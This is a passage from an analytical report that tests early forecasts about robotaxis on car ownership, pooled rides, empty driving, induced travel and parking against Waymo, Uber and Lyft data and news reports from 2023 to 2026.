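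The 0.7% is also hard to apply to robotaxis because registrations include the cars people buy to drive for Uber. In a city with a million cars, if drivers bought 12,000 and passengers got rid of 5,000, registrations would rise by 7,000, or 0.7%, even though ride-hailing led some passengers to give up their cars. With robotaxis, no drivers would buy cars, so only the fall of 5,000 would remain, apart from the robotaxis themselves. The same 0.7% rise could equally have come from drivers buying 7,000 cars and passengers giving up none. Ward and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

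Uber and Lyft made 15% of all weekday vehicle trips within San Francisco in 2016, according to an official estimate cited by Ward and colleagues. They also cite a survey of riders in the city, published that year, which concluded that ride-hailing probably hadn't influenced car ownership.

### What is known about robotaxi cities

No one appears to have done a causal study of whether robotaxis lead people to sell a car or go without one. The experiment by Shen and colleagues measured only rides.

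Counting cars per household in the cities with the most robotaxis doesn't help much to judge the forecasts. San Francisco is dense and parking there is expensive, so roughly three in ten households had no car long before Waymo carried paying passengers in the city. Even if each of Waymo's local cars had since replaced eight private ones, the average across the city's about 360,000 households would have fallen by less than 0.03 cars, too little to detect.

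A good study of how robotaxis affect car ownership is still possible. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company extended its service in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within about a week in October. Researchers could follow car registrations on both sides of the old boundaries, much as Ward and colleagues compared cities with and without Uber. They would need several years of data, and the boundaries would have to stay fixed long enough to leave a comparison group.

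### Is it too early to tell?

The first reason to wait before judging the forecasts about car ownership is price. In their 2014 paper, Fagnant and Kockelman cite an estimate that shared self-driving cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, would cost 18 to 34 cents a mile to provide. At 34 cents, Waymo's average California ride of 4.25 miles would cost about $1.45 to provide. Waymo has charged more than Uber and Lyft. Few people have been offered the low fares that were expected to make them sell their cars.

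Coverage is also incomplete and can shrink with little warning. A San Francisco resident who sold her car in October 2026 because Waymo could drive her on the freeway would have lost that option in November. The company calls the freeway restriction temporary, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026), but selling a car is a commitment for years, and most people would want to know that the service will remain available.

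Waiting times are probably also longer than the forecasters assumed. The Austin simulation had about seven cars per square mile. In September, Waymo had fewer than four per square mile in the San Francisco area and about two in Austin. Fewer customers compete for Waymo's cars, but the nearest free one will often be further away than in the simulation.

The long life of existing cars may also delay any change in ownership. Schoettle and Sivak put the average age of a car on American roads at 11.4 years, so a household that bought one in 2022 may not consider replacing it until the 2030s. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco only in mid-2024. The first effect may well be that some households don't replace a second car when it breaks down, which would take years to show up in the statistics.

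Waymo's fleet may soon be much larger. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company also hoped to have 8,000 by the end of 2026. It had fewer than 4,500 in November, so it looks unlikely to meet the 2026 target. Even if 20,000 robotaxis each replaced nine cars, they would remove only 180,000, less than 0.1% of the cars in the United States. By the end of 2027, the effect might be detectable in a few neighbourhoods, but not in national figures.

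The other view is that people want to own a car for reasons that cheaper rides won't remove. Fagnant and colleagues mention, for example, that owners can lock up belongings in their cars, keep child seats installed, and leave a mess. A car in the driveway is also available in an emergency, when everyone else may be trying to book a ride. Americans already pay a lot for cars they rarely use. In the survey data that Fagnant and Kockelman cite, only about 10% of household vehicles are in use at any given time.

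Idle cars are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. A commuter's car sits idle all day, but it is parked at the office, where no one at home can use it. Self-driving cars are supposed to solve that problem. Ride-hailing is somewhat better evidence. It gave people in hundreds of cities a car on demand, but car registrations per person did not fall on average, so availability alone doesn't seem to be enough to reduce ownership. However, the rides were never cheap enough to replace a daily commute.

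The two views make different predictions about people who live in the middle of a robotaxi area and drive very little. Four $20 rides a week cost about $4,200 a year, less than half of the $9,000 that Zimmer gave as the cost of owning a car. If most of these people keep their cars even after a few years of reliable service, money was not what stopped them from selling. If they start selling, the forecasters were right about at least some households. For now, poor coverage and high prices are enough to explain why ownership has not visibly fallen, whether or not people are attached to their cars. The most plausible early effect is the one Fagnant and colleagues described, in which families with several cars give up one and keep another for everything else.

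### Scoring the forecasts

Fagnant and colleagues' Austin paper and Schoettle and Sivak's report, both published between 2010 and 2015, estimate how much car ownership would fall, but neither gives a date.

| Part | Shared cars in Austin (Fagnant and colleagues) | Verdict | Self-driving family cars (Schoettle and Sivak) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Shared cars serve 1.3% of the region's trips, with waits of about a minute, and users give up their cars | Condition not met | Households own cars that can drive home empty, and share them whenever trips don't overlap | Condition not met |
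| Direction | Fewer private cars | No data | Fewer cars per household | Condition not met |
| Size | About nine private cars replaced by each shared one | Condition not met | At most 43% fewer cars | Condition not met |
| Date | None given | Blank | None given | Blank |
| Mechanism | One car makes many times more trips a day than a private car | Right | Family members take turns with one car | Condition not met |

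The rating "right" applies only to the claim that a shared car can do the work of several private ones. The Austin simulation's figure of 28.5 trips a day looks too high so far, but it is too early to call it wrong because Waymo serves a much smaller share of trips than the simulation assumed. The direction of change in car ownership is rated "no data" because enough people now use robotaxis for researchers to study whether they are giving up their cars, but nobody has yet published a result.

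## Shared rides, empty driving and traffic

Robotaxis could replace most of a city's cars and still make its traffic worse, because traffic depends on the total distance that vehicles drive. Most private cars are parked at any given time, so a much smaller fleet could drive as much as the cars it replaced, or more. Forecasters who expected total distance to fall or stay about the same usually assumed that strangers would share rides, the cars would rarely drive empty, and people would keep making the same trips.

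### Matching taxi trips in Manhattan

Much of the optimism about pooling came from a study of ordinary taxis by a team mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks* (Santi, Resta and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) analysed about 150 million taxi trips in Manhattan in 2011.

The method starts with a limit on how much delay a passenger will accept. Suppose Ann wants to go from 42nd Street to 14th Street, and a minute later Ben wants to go from 38th Street to Houston Street. A route counts only if they are in the taxi together for part of it. That leaves four routes, because the taxi can pick up either person first and drop off either person first. The researchers estimated the travel times for each route and called two trips shareable if, on at least one route, both passengers would set off and arrive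 within the permitted delay compared with riding alone.

Next, the researchers built a network with a point for each trip and a line between every two trips that could be shared. In the main version of the model, each trip can be paired with only one other, so a bad choice leaves other passengers alone. Suppose four trips, A, B, C and D, form a chain in which each can share only with its neighbours. Pairing B with C leaves A and D in separate taxis, for a total of three, while pairing A with B and C with D takes only two. The researchers used a standard technique called maximum matching to find either the largest possible number of pairs or the pairs that saved the most travel time.

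A dispatcher who knew all the trips in advance could pair 94.5% of them with delays of no more than a minute. Real dispatchers don't know this, so Santi and colleagues also tested one who could combine only trips starting within a minute of each other. That dispatcher could pair fewer than 30% of trips with a one-minute limit on delays, but nearly all of them with a five-minute limit. With the five-minute limit, total travel time fell by 32%. Pooling in this model doesn't reduce the time taxis spend without passengers, and the saving was about 24% when that time was included.

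They also removed taxis from the data at random to test whether pooling would work in places with fewer customers. About 100,000 trips a day, a quarter of Manhattan's usual number, were enough to match nearly every trip with another, at least when the dispatcher knew all the trips in advance. The researchers took this as a sign that pooling could work in much less busy cities. But Manhattan covers only about 23 square miles, so 100,000 trips a day is more than 4,000 per square mile, compared with about 100 for Waymo's California service.

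We can't tell from the model whether people would agree to share rides. Santi and colleagues took split fares and other benefits as a hint of "wide passenger acceptance", and left the psychological limits on sharing to future research.

### Lisbon with and without pooling

The International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015) examined how pooling rides would affect a city where self-driving cars had replaced every private car and bus. The forum is an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. The carmaker Nissan and the tyre maker Michelin took part in the project.

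The simulation is based on the 1.2 million trips made within Lisbon each day. People make the same trips at the same times as before. They walk if the distance is under a kilometre, take the metro if it serves both ends of the trip well, and otherwise ride in a shared self-driving car. In some scenarios, the metro is also removed.

In the pooled version, up to eight people can share a vehicle. Nobody waits more than five minutes, and sharing adds at most 20% to the travel time and never more than ten minutes. In the unpooled version, each car takes one passenger at a time. The forum also simulated a partial transition, in which private cars carry half of the trips that shared cars would otherwise carry.

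| Scenario | Cars needed (today = 100) | Distance cars drive on a weekday (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with metro | 10 | 106 |
| Pooled, no metro | 13 | 122 |
| Unpooled, with metro | 17 | 144 |
| Unpooled, no metro | 23 | 189 |
| Half pooled and half private cars, with metro | 78 | 130 |
| Half unpooled and half private cars, with metro | 82 | 151 |

Where the metro keeps running, the pooled fleet needs 38% fewer cars than the unpooled one and drives 26% less. Even without pooling, the number of cars falls by more than four-fifths, but driving rises by 44%, so in that sense at least, pooling matters more for traffic than for car numbers.

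The pooled fleet still drives 6% further than today's cars, mainly because it also carries people who used to take the bus. The International Transport Forum attributes about 30% of the pooled fleet's distance to these passengers. The rest of the increase comes from empty cars moving to their next job and from detours to collect people. However, the comparison counts only cars, and buses account for 13% of the distance vehicles drive in Lisbon. If today's figure included buses, the pooled fleet's distance might be slightly lower than today's total.

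A partial transition to robotaxis is worse for traffic than full pooling, partly because the model puts half of the former bus passengers in private cars. This is a strange assumption, since many bus passengers don't own a car. Still, none of the mixed scenarios had less traffic than today, which matters because a long period with both robotaxis and private cars on the road is far more likely than a sudden switch to an all-robotaxi city.

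### Uber Pool and Lyft's shared rides

Uber began selling pooled rides as Uber Pool in 2014, and Lyft introduced its own version. Passengers paid less and accepted that the car might stop for someone else. Both companies suspended the services in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

When pooling came back, Lyft offered an extra discount to people who booked a shared ride early, and Uber cut the fare further if it found a second passenger. Neither scheme caught on, according to *Case—Calyber*, a teaching case about ridesharing. Lyft stopped offering shared rides in 2023. Its chief executive, David Risher, said the problem was that "they take people out of their way". Uber kept a pooled option under the name UberX Share.

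The pandemic discouraged people from sharing rides with strangers, so the record before 2020 is a fairer test, but that record was also poor. In *Can Sharing a Ride Make for Less Traffic?* (2021), the transport consultant Bruce Schaller compared the distance that Uber and Lyft cars drove with the distance that vehicles would have driven if the passengers had travelled as they did before ride-hailing. After accounting for pooling and empty miles, he found that driving for these trips rose by 97% in Chicago, 114% in New York, 118% in San Francisco and 157% in Boston. These percentages apply only to trips that people made by ride-hailing, not to all traffic in each city.

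Only a minority of passengers had switched from their own cars, and most of these rode alone. Pooled rides mainly attracted people who would otherwise have taken public transport, walked or cycled. This is close to the worst result for traffic, because a pooled ride saves no driving if both passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

Schaller's numbers depend on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which is hard to measure, as Hall's example of the woman who sold her car shows. But this uncertainty can't justify the forecast that ride-hailing would cut traffic. About 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty, so every 100 miles with a passenger come with about 67 without one. Even if every passenger would otherwise have driven, unpooled rides would increase total mileage.

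### What the MIT work left out

Carlo Ratti directs the MIT lab behind the taxi study and co-wrote the study. In September 2023, he and John Rossant, who founded the data-sharing platform CoMotion and had not worked on the study, published an opinion piece in the San Francisco Chronicle titled *Uber was supposed to help traffic. It didn't*. Ratti and Rossant (2023) admitted that the case for ride-sharing had been wrong and warned that robotaxis would repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

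Slashdot's *Uber Was Supposed to Help Traffic. It Didn't* quotes the researchers at length. They say the research was technically right but "had not taken into account changes in human behavior". Cheaper car rides drew people away from walking, buses and subways. They add that ride-hailing trips produced 69% more carbon dioxide on average than the trips they replaced.

Santi and colleagues wrote that a more efficient taxi system could "generate increased demand", and that the city might meet it with as many taxis as before or even more. They saw this as a benefit, since more people would get a cheap ride, but they didn't subtract the effect of this demand from the savings, which were what people remembered. The International Transport Forum pointed out in 2015 that the model left out how passengers would respond to lower fares.

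In *Pollyanna's ride-sharing breakthrough*, published by the urban policy site City Observatory, Joe Cortright made a similar criticism of a later MIT study by Javier Alonso-Mora and colleagues. They had calculated that 3,000 four-passenger cars could serve 98% of New York's taxi demand, with an average wait of 2.8 minutes and an average delay of 3.5 minutes. Cortright objected that the researchers had treated taxi demand as fixed. Manhattan had about 360,000 taxi rides a day, against about 2.8 million public transport trips to or from the borough. A cheap pooled service would attract some of those public transport passengers.

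If pooling cuts taxi travel by 32%, as in the more realistic version of the 2014 study, a 47% rise in rides would return it to its original level (1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47), assuming the new rides are as long as the old ones. That is about 170,000 extra rides, or only 6% of the public transport trips.

Cortright's other objection was that taxi customers pay for privacy and a predictable arrival time as well as transport, and shared taxis offer less privacy and predictability. With an average delay of 3.5 minutes, some passengers will be delayed much longer, and they can't know in advance when that will happen.

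He seems to have been right on both points. Uber and Lyft are also an unusually direct test of the 2014 study, because it was about taxis with human drivers and they offer nearly the same service.

### Would people pool in a robotaxi?

Pooling may be even less popular in self-driving cars, because passengers save less by sharing when fares are lower. If a ride costs $20 and pooling takes 30% off, the passenger saves $6 for accepting a detour and a stranger. If removing the driver eventually lowers the fare to $6, the same discount saves only $1.80 for the same detour. Passengers may also feel less comfortable with a stranger when there is no driver in the car. On the other hand, people who can't afford a $20 ride even with the discount might happily share one for about $4.

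Hardly anyone can currently choose a pooled robotaxi ride. Waymo's standard service gives each booking its own car, and no robotaxi company appears to sell pooled rides on a large scale.

Waymo carried 19.3 million passengers on 13.8 million trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025, or 1.4 passengers per trip. Abdelhalim reads this as a sign that people rarely share rides, but the figure measures party size and would count a couple going to dinner the same as two strangers with separate bookings. Santi and colleagues estimated that New York taxis carried about 1.3 passengers per trip with almost no pooling, so a number like 1.4 is what one would expect from friends and families travelling together.

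A Waymo car carries about as many people per passenger trip as a private car. Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, cite an average of 1.5 people per trip in American household vehicles, including the driver. But private cars almost never drive empty. Averaged over all its miles, including the empty ones, a Waymo car carries only about 0.8 people.

### Empty miles on one scale

California requires robotaxi companies to divide the distance their cars drive into three periods. In the first, the car has no booking and is waiting or moving to a better position. In the second, it is on the way to pick up a passenger. In the third, it has a passenger aboard. Abdelhalim counts the first two periods as empty driving, or deadheading.

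By that definition, Waymo's cars drove 86.3 million miles and carried passengers for 53.6% of them. The share was 36% in August 2023, the first month of full commercial service. It rose as the company grew, then levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. Empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8.

Simulations usually report empty driving as an addition to the distance passengers travel, so the Californian figures need converting before they can be compared. The conversion is:

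Empty miles per 100 passenger miles = 100 × (empty share ÷ passenger share)

For the whole period, this gives 100 × (46.4 ÷ 53.6), or about 87. According to the International Transport Forum's summary of Fagnant and Kockelman's 2014 simulation of a city like Austin, the total distance driven rose by 11% compared with people driving their own cars. Most of the rise came from cars repositioning themselves or collecting the next passenger.

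| Service | Share of miles with a passenger | Empty miles per 100 passenger miles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shared cars (Fagnant and Kockelman) | About 90% | About 11 |
| Uber and Lyft (estimate cited by Abdelhalim) | Less than 60% | More than 67 |
| Waymo in California, August 2023 | 36% | About 178 |
| Waymo in California, August 2023 to December 2025 | 53.6% | About 87 |
| Waymo in California, from mid-2025 | 55–57% | 75–82 |

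The simulation underestimated empty driving by a factor of about seven compared with Waymo's best sustained results. Its estimate of trips per car was much closer, within a factor of two. Uber and Lyft had slightly lower rates of empty driving than Waymo, but still far higher than the simulation predicted, so the problem isn't specific to one company or to self-driving technology.

### Why the cars drive empty so much

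Waymo's cars do most of their empty driving before anyone has booked them. Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* reports an analysis by a researcher named Raifman, who found that 44% of the company's miles were empty and that cars drove two-thirds of those miles while waiting for a request. On the table's scale, the cars drove about 52 miles waiting and repositioning, and another 26 on the way to pick-ups, for every 100 passenger miles.

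In the simulations, a car that wasn't needed elsewhere could stop where it was without having to find a legal space or pay for one, which real cars often can't do. Waymo's cars are also electric and have to drive empty to depots for charging and cleaning, and a depot is seldom next to the last passenger's destination.

In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), Waymo argues that it has every reason to cut empty miles because it pays for the energy, wear and risk of each one, whereas Uber and Lyft leave those costs to their drivers. Its preferred solution is to let cars park at the kerb between rides. Researchers at two University of California campuses modelled this at Waymo's request and found that it reduced empty driving. A Waymo representative made the same case for New York in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo Traffic* (2026).

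Companies have an incentive to limit empty driving, but the price of parking can weaken it. Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* estimates that parking Waymo's cars for the hours they spent cruising between trips would have cost $17–27 million at typical rates in downtown San Francisco and Los Angeles. If parking costs more than the electricity and wear from driving around, a company will keep the car moving to save money. Chase made a similar prediction about private owners in 2014, when she imagined her car circling the block while she bought a present.

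Fleets also face a trade-off between empty miles and waiting times. A company could avoid repositioning by leaving each car where its last passenger got out, but the next customer might be five miles away. Sending cars to busy areas in advance shortens waits but puts more cars on the road without a booking.

### Could a bigger fleet close the gap?

More cars and customers should help, because the nearest free car will usually be closer. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is:

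Distance in miles = 1 ÷ (2 × √free cars per square mile)

With one free car per square mile, the average distance to the nearest free car is half a mile, and with four it is a quarter of a mile. Halving the distance takes four times as many free cars, so each added car shortens it by less as the fleet grows.

Even if Waymo's cars drove no miles while waiting, they would still drive about 26 miles to pick-ups for every 100 passenger miles, more than twice the simulation's total of 11 for all empty driving. Cutting the 26 to 11 would take almost six times as many free cars per square mile, assuming that trips stayed the same length. This isn't impossible, since Fagnant and Kockelman's imaginary city had about 17 shared cars per square mile and Waymo has fewer than four in the San Francisco area. But pick-ups would then account for all 11 miles, leaving none for the driving that repositioning,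 charging and parking require.

Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, is more optimistic. He uses the fall in Waymo's empty share, from about 63% in 2023 to about 44%, as evidence that robotaxi companies learn and adapt, and he criticises earlier research for assuming the cars couldn't. He has a point about the first two years, because a new service with few customers will always have a high empty share, and the forecasts weren't about new services.

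Developments since mid-2025 are harder to fit with that view. Waymo's cars continued to wait less between trips, about 18 minutes by the end of that year, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period. The fleet and the number of customers also grew, yet the share of miles with a passenger stayed at 55–57%. One explanation is that Waymo was expanding into suburbs, which spread the additional cars over a larger area. If so, the share might improve once the company stops expanding.

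The latest figures don't show an improvement yet. The jump in unbooked miles that Hubbard reported for the third quarter of 2026 brought the share of miles driven empty back to nearly half, although Waymo's freeway pause may explain some of the jump. Based on the evidence, I think empty driving can fall well below its current level, particularly with cheap kerbside parking, but 11 empty miles per 100 was never realistic for a service with short waits.

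### Does easier travel lead to more driving?

In a 2012 article, *Managing Autonomous Transportation Demand*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that self-driving cars could increase driving by making it cheaper and easier. Someone who values her time at $20 an hour will treat a 30-minute drive as costing $10, on top of the petrol. If she can read or sleep on the way, and minds the journey only half as much, the cost of her time falls to $5. Some trips she wouldn't have made before will then be worthwhile. Smith and Wansley repeated the warning in 2026, adding that lower costs in money or time may also encourage sprawl.

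Many researchers have since modelled this. The civil engineers Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly combined the results of 26 studies, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026). *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the average modelled increase in total driving was 5.95%. The average was 5.3% for shared self-driving cars and 6.9% for unshared ones.

These are averages of forecasts, so they can't confirm that a forecast was right. Riggs objects that most of the underlying studies rely on simulations and on travel surveys from before robotaxis existed. They also assume that self-driving makes travel less of a burden, which leads almost automatically to a forecast of more driving. Two dozen models that share this assumption therefore don't provide independent evidence for it.

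Riggs thinks the models exaggerate the increase. This may be true of the part that comes from people travelling more, but for robotaxis the averages look low, if anything. If robotaxis took over a tenth of a city's car travel and drove 80 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger, total driving would rise by 8% without anyone making extra trips. If they took over all of it, the rise would be 80%, close to the 89% for Lisbon's unpooled fleet without a metro.

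The best measurement of extra rides is still the 23.2% weekly increase that Shen and colleagues found on one platform. The effect on traffic depends on what the additional rides replaced, so 23.2% more rides doesn't necessarily mean 23.2% more travel. The table below shows the effect for a four-mile ride, based on 80 empty miles per 100 passenger miles for the robotaxi and a 40% empty share for Uber and Lyft. The robotaxi drives 7.2 miles in every case.

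| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Miles driven without the robotaxi | Change in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 6.7 | +0.5 |
| Driven her own car | 4 | +3.2 |
| Taken a bus or train, walked or cycled | 0 | +7.2 |
| Stayed at home | 0 | +7.2 |

Only the last row is induced travel, and it adds no more driving than replacing a walk does, assuming the bus or train would have run anyway. The first row matters because some customers in Shen and colleagues' study seem to have switched from competing apps. If most of the additional rides came from those apps, total driving would have barely changed.

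YipitData's small panel of Uber customers has the same problem, and the people in it who started using Waymo were already unusually frequent riders. Neither source records how far people drove their own cars, so neither can measure total driving.

Robotaxis are also a poor test of Smith's main argument. A passenger in an Uber can already read or sleep, so replacing the driver with a computer doesn't free up any more of her time, and a Waymo ride has usually cost more than an Uber. The people who would gain much more free time are those who drive themselves now and would own a self-driving car. If the customers in Shen and colleagues' study did travel more, it was probably because they liked the ride or enjoyed having the car to themselves.

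Robotaxis don't yet drive enough to have a measurable effect on congestion across California. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they account for about 0.04% of the more than 300 billion miles Californians drive each year. Testing the more hopeful forecasts would also take a fleet many times larger. The International Transport Forum thought automated cars might improve traffic flow enough to offset some of the additional distance driven, but a few robotaxis among human drivers can't do much to smooth traffic.

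### How the traffic forecasts score

None of these forecasts includes a date for the effect on traffic, so the verdicts depend on the forecasts' conditions and on what has happened to individual rides.

| Forecast | Condition | Expected effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santi and colleagues | Taxi passengers accept strangers and delays of up to five minutes | 24–32% less taxi travel time | Condition not met |
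| International Transport Forum, pooled fleet | Shared cars replace all private cars and buses, and passengers pool | 6–22% more driving | Condition not met |
| International Transport Forum, unpooled fleet | Shared cars replace all private cars and buses, with one passenger at a time | 44–89% more driving | Condition not met |
| Fagnant and Kockelman | Shared cars serve 3.5% of trips in a mid-sized city, with very short waits | More driving because of empty miles | Direction: right |
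| Fagnant and Kockelman | As above | About 11% more driving | Size: condition not met |
| Smith | Self-driving makes travel cheaper in money or time | More travel | Condition not met |

The forecasts marked "condition not met" differ in how likely their conditions are to be met. Smith's condition will hold for many people as soon as companies sell affordable self-driving cars to families. The pooled Lisbon fleet depends on people sharing rides, which most Uber and Lyft customers declined to do even at a discount, so it has become less plausible since 2015. The unpooled fleet, which makes traffic much worse, is closer to what robotaxi companies are building.

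Researchers could properly test Fagnant and Kockelman's 11% estimate long before robotaxis serve 3.5% of a region's trips. Central San Francisco probably has the densest robotaxi service in the country, so comparing how far the cars drive empty there and in the suburbs could show how quickly empty driving falls as service gets denser. Waymo has that information, but the public version of its filings gives empty miles only for California as a whole.

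## Parking and suburban growth

A private car takes up a parking space at home all night and another at the office all day. A robotaxi drops its passenger at the office and leaves for its next job, which accounts for some of its empty miles. Forecasters expected the reduced need for parking to free a lot of land in city centres. Some also expected self-driving cars to use up land at the edge of cities, because people who don't have to drive may accept a longer commute.

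### Why forecasters expected less parking

Five people who each own a car, with one parking space at home and one at work, use ten spaces. If they sold their cars and shared one robotaxi with a single depot space, they would need nine fewer.

Someone who takes a robotaxi to the office instead of driving frees a parking space at work right away, but she frees the one at home only when she sells her car. If she used to take the bus, switching to a robotaxi frees neither space. Nobody has yet published evidence that robotaxi passengers sell their cars.

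In *Exploring the Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Parking Demand*, Zhang and colleagues (2015) simulated a shared fleet of self-driving cars in a hypothetical city. They found that if 2% of the market adopted the fleet, it could eliminate up to 90% of those adopters' parking demand. The 90% was the best result from several ways of running the fleet. If the adopters had parked about as much as everyone else, parking demand across the city would fall by at most 1.8% (0.9 × 2%).

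In June 2015, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that self-driving cars could free more than 5.7 billion square metres of American parking (Bertoncello and Wee, 2015, *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world*). That is about 2,200 square miles, or roughly 190 million parking spaces if each takes 30 square metres including room to manoeuvre. Bertoncello and Wee don't show the calculation, but they say one cause is that spaces can be 15% tighter, because a car that parks itself after its passengers get out doesn't need room to open its doors.

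The country would need 38 billion square metres of parking, nearly the area of Switzerland, for tighter spaces alone to save that much. The Register's *Bad news* (2015), which reported the same estimate a few months earlier, also predicts that automatic taxis will reduce car ownership, and dates the saving to 2050. Bertoncello and Wee date it to the period after self-driving cars become the main means of transport.

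*Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, 2014), a guide for policymakers from the research organisation RAND, argued that city centres could need less parking even if nobody shared a car, because a private self-driving car could drop off its owner and park itself somewhere cheaper outside the centre. It cited an estimate that parking took up about 31% of the land in the central business districts of 41 major cities, and suggested that centres could become denser if they needed less of it. However, the same number of cars would still need parking elsewhere, and they would have to drive there and back.

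Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, examined how private owners might avoid paying for parking. Besides going home or circling, as in Chase's hell scenario, their cars could look for free spaces on residential streets. He also pointed out that a shared fleet would have to park or cruise when demand was low, as taxis do now. Cities also have parking revenue at stake. RAND's *Bargain-Hunting Robocars Could Spell the End for Downtown Parking* (2019) put Seattle's annual income at about $37 million from meters, $39 million from taxes on commercial car parks and $21 million from fines.

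### Depots and charging sites

Robotaxis need parking because they have to wait somewhere when demand is low and while they charge. They need little land. At 30 square metres each, Waymo's roughly 1,200 Bay Area cars would fit on about nine acres. But cars drive farther empty when their depot is far from customers, so the company wants sites in the parts of the city where land is most valuable.

SFist's *Latest Robotaxi Criticism Claims They're Blocking SF Housing Development* (2025) examines a San Francisco Chronicle list of seven proposed building sites in the city that their owners had rented out for robotaxi storage or electric-car charging. Waymo was storing cars at 777 Harrison Street, where a developer had applied to build 572 homes, and at 350 Pacific Avenue, where 78 homes were planned. Another 15 homes were planned at a third Waymo site.

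Several other entries are weaker evidence that robotaxis were delaying housing. One site was due to become a hotel, another a laboratory building, and a third was a Tesla charging station. All seven projects had only applied for permission, so some owners may have been earning rent from land they couldn't yet build on. SFist notes that homes are likely to be more profitable eventually, which would make the depots temporary.

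The dispute was still going on 20 months later, when Eskenazi (2026), in *Are autonomous vehicles and San Francisco development on a collision course?*, wrote that it makes sense to keep robotaxis close to their customers, but that housing would also make sense on those sites. The city has turned down at least one depot. CBS News' *SF supervisors reject proposed Waymo private lot* reports that at the hearing over a warehouse at 301 Toland Street, an opponent of the plan said unionized delivery workers feared for their jobs.

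Forecasters imagined that garages would become homes, but Tesla planned to use one in San Francisco for robotaxis. In November 2025, the city's Planning Commission gave Tesla permission to turn a public garage at 825 Sansome Street into a part-private building with chargers for a self-driving fleet. Tesla later abandoned the plan (Mission Local, 2026). In San Antonio, the zoning commission voted 8–2 in July 2026 for a change that allows a robotaxi car park and charging station, according to the San Antonio Report.

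When a company hasn't built enough chargers for its self-driving cars, they compete with other electric cars for public ones. Waymo opened in San Diego in September 2026, and within two months electric-car owners were complaining that they had to queue because its cars filled public fast-charging stations, according to *Waymo fleet crowds San Diego chargers, straining EV access* (Hsu, 2026). None of the parking forecasts described here counted the time a car spends at a charger.

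### Parking on the street

Waymo's cars also park on ordinary streets between trips. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) reports complaints from Westchester, a neighbourhood near the city's main airport. One resident said Waymos stopped outside his house six to twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning. Another complained that they took spaces on a street already full of travellers' cars. Waymo replied that parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and gets cars to riders faster. A city councilmember said the practice broke the city's rules and that the company had agreed to stop it in Westchester.

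Waymo's argument has some merit, because a car that parks for 20 minutes isn't adding to traffic during that time. But it may park far from where its last passenger would have parked. Downtown might gain spaces while Westchester loses them, and a citywide count could miss both changes.

San Francisco's parking tickets roughly show how the problem has grown. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), and the 2024 fleet size comes from heise online's *Waymo*.

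| Period | Waymo's tickets in San Francisco | Waymo's fleet | Tickets per car at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | About 300 in the city | About 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | More than 800 in the Bay Area (August) | About 5 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | More than 1,200 in the Bay Area | About 6 |

The last column is approximate because the fleet was growing and some Bay Area cars work outside the city, but tickets rose faster than the number of cars. Waymo's fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. At six tickets per car a year, the company pays about $2 per car per day, which is not much of a deterrent. However, Waymo's 2025 total was equal to only about a third of one percent of the roughly 1.2 million parking tickets San Francisco issued in 2024.

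Waymo had received 83 tickets worth $9,325 in Austin by July 2026, according to *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* (Vargas, 2026).

### More stops at the kerb

Robotaxis replace long-term parking with short stops. If Waymo's Bay Area cars each give 24 rides a day, the fleet stops about 58,000 times a day to pick up or drop off passengers. A kerb space that holds one office worker's car for ten hours could in theory handle 300 two-minute stops in that time. In practice it would handle far fewer, because people tend to travel at the same times, such as nine in the morning or the end of a concert.

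Researchers expected less parking to bring more pick-ups and drop-offs at the kerb. *The impacts of automated vehicles on Center city parking*, which models downtown San Francisco, warns that cars pulling in and out could disrupt traffic at peak hours. *Curb Allocation and Pick-Up Drop-Off Aggregation for a Shared Autonomous Vehicle Fleet* (Hunter, Kockelman and Djavadian, 2024) simulates a service in Austin whose downtown passengers walk to fixed pick-up points. The spacing of those points significantly changed how many people used the service and how far the cars drove. The best arrangement found for the region's core 80 square miles had 4,000 cars and pick-up points three blocks apart.

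Hunter and colleagues thought self-driving cars were unlikely to double-park as human taxi drivers do, because their owners would want to avoid liability. The tickets suggest they were too optimistic about how carefully the cars would stop, although the totals don't separate double-parking from other offences.

Some cities have begun to manage these stops. Tempe, next to Phoenix, controls where robotaxis can stop along more than five and a half miles of downtown kerb, according to Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*.

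### Has demand for parking fallen?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how robotaxis have changed parking use in any city. San Francisco is the obvious place to look, but other causes affect parking use there much more.

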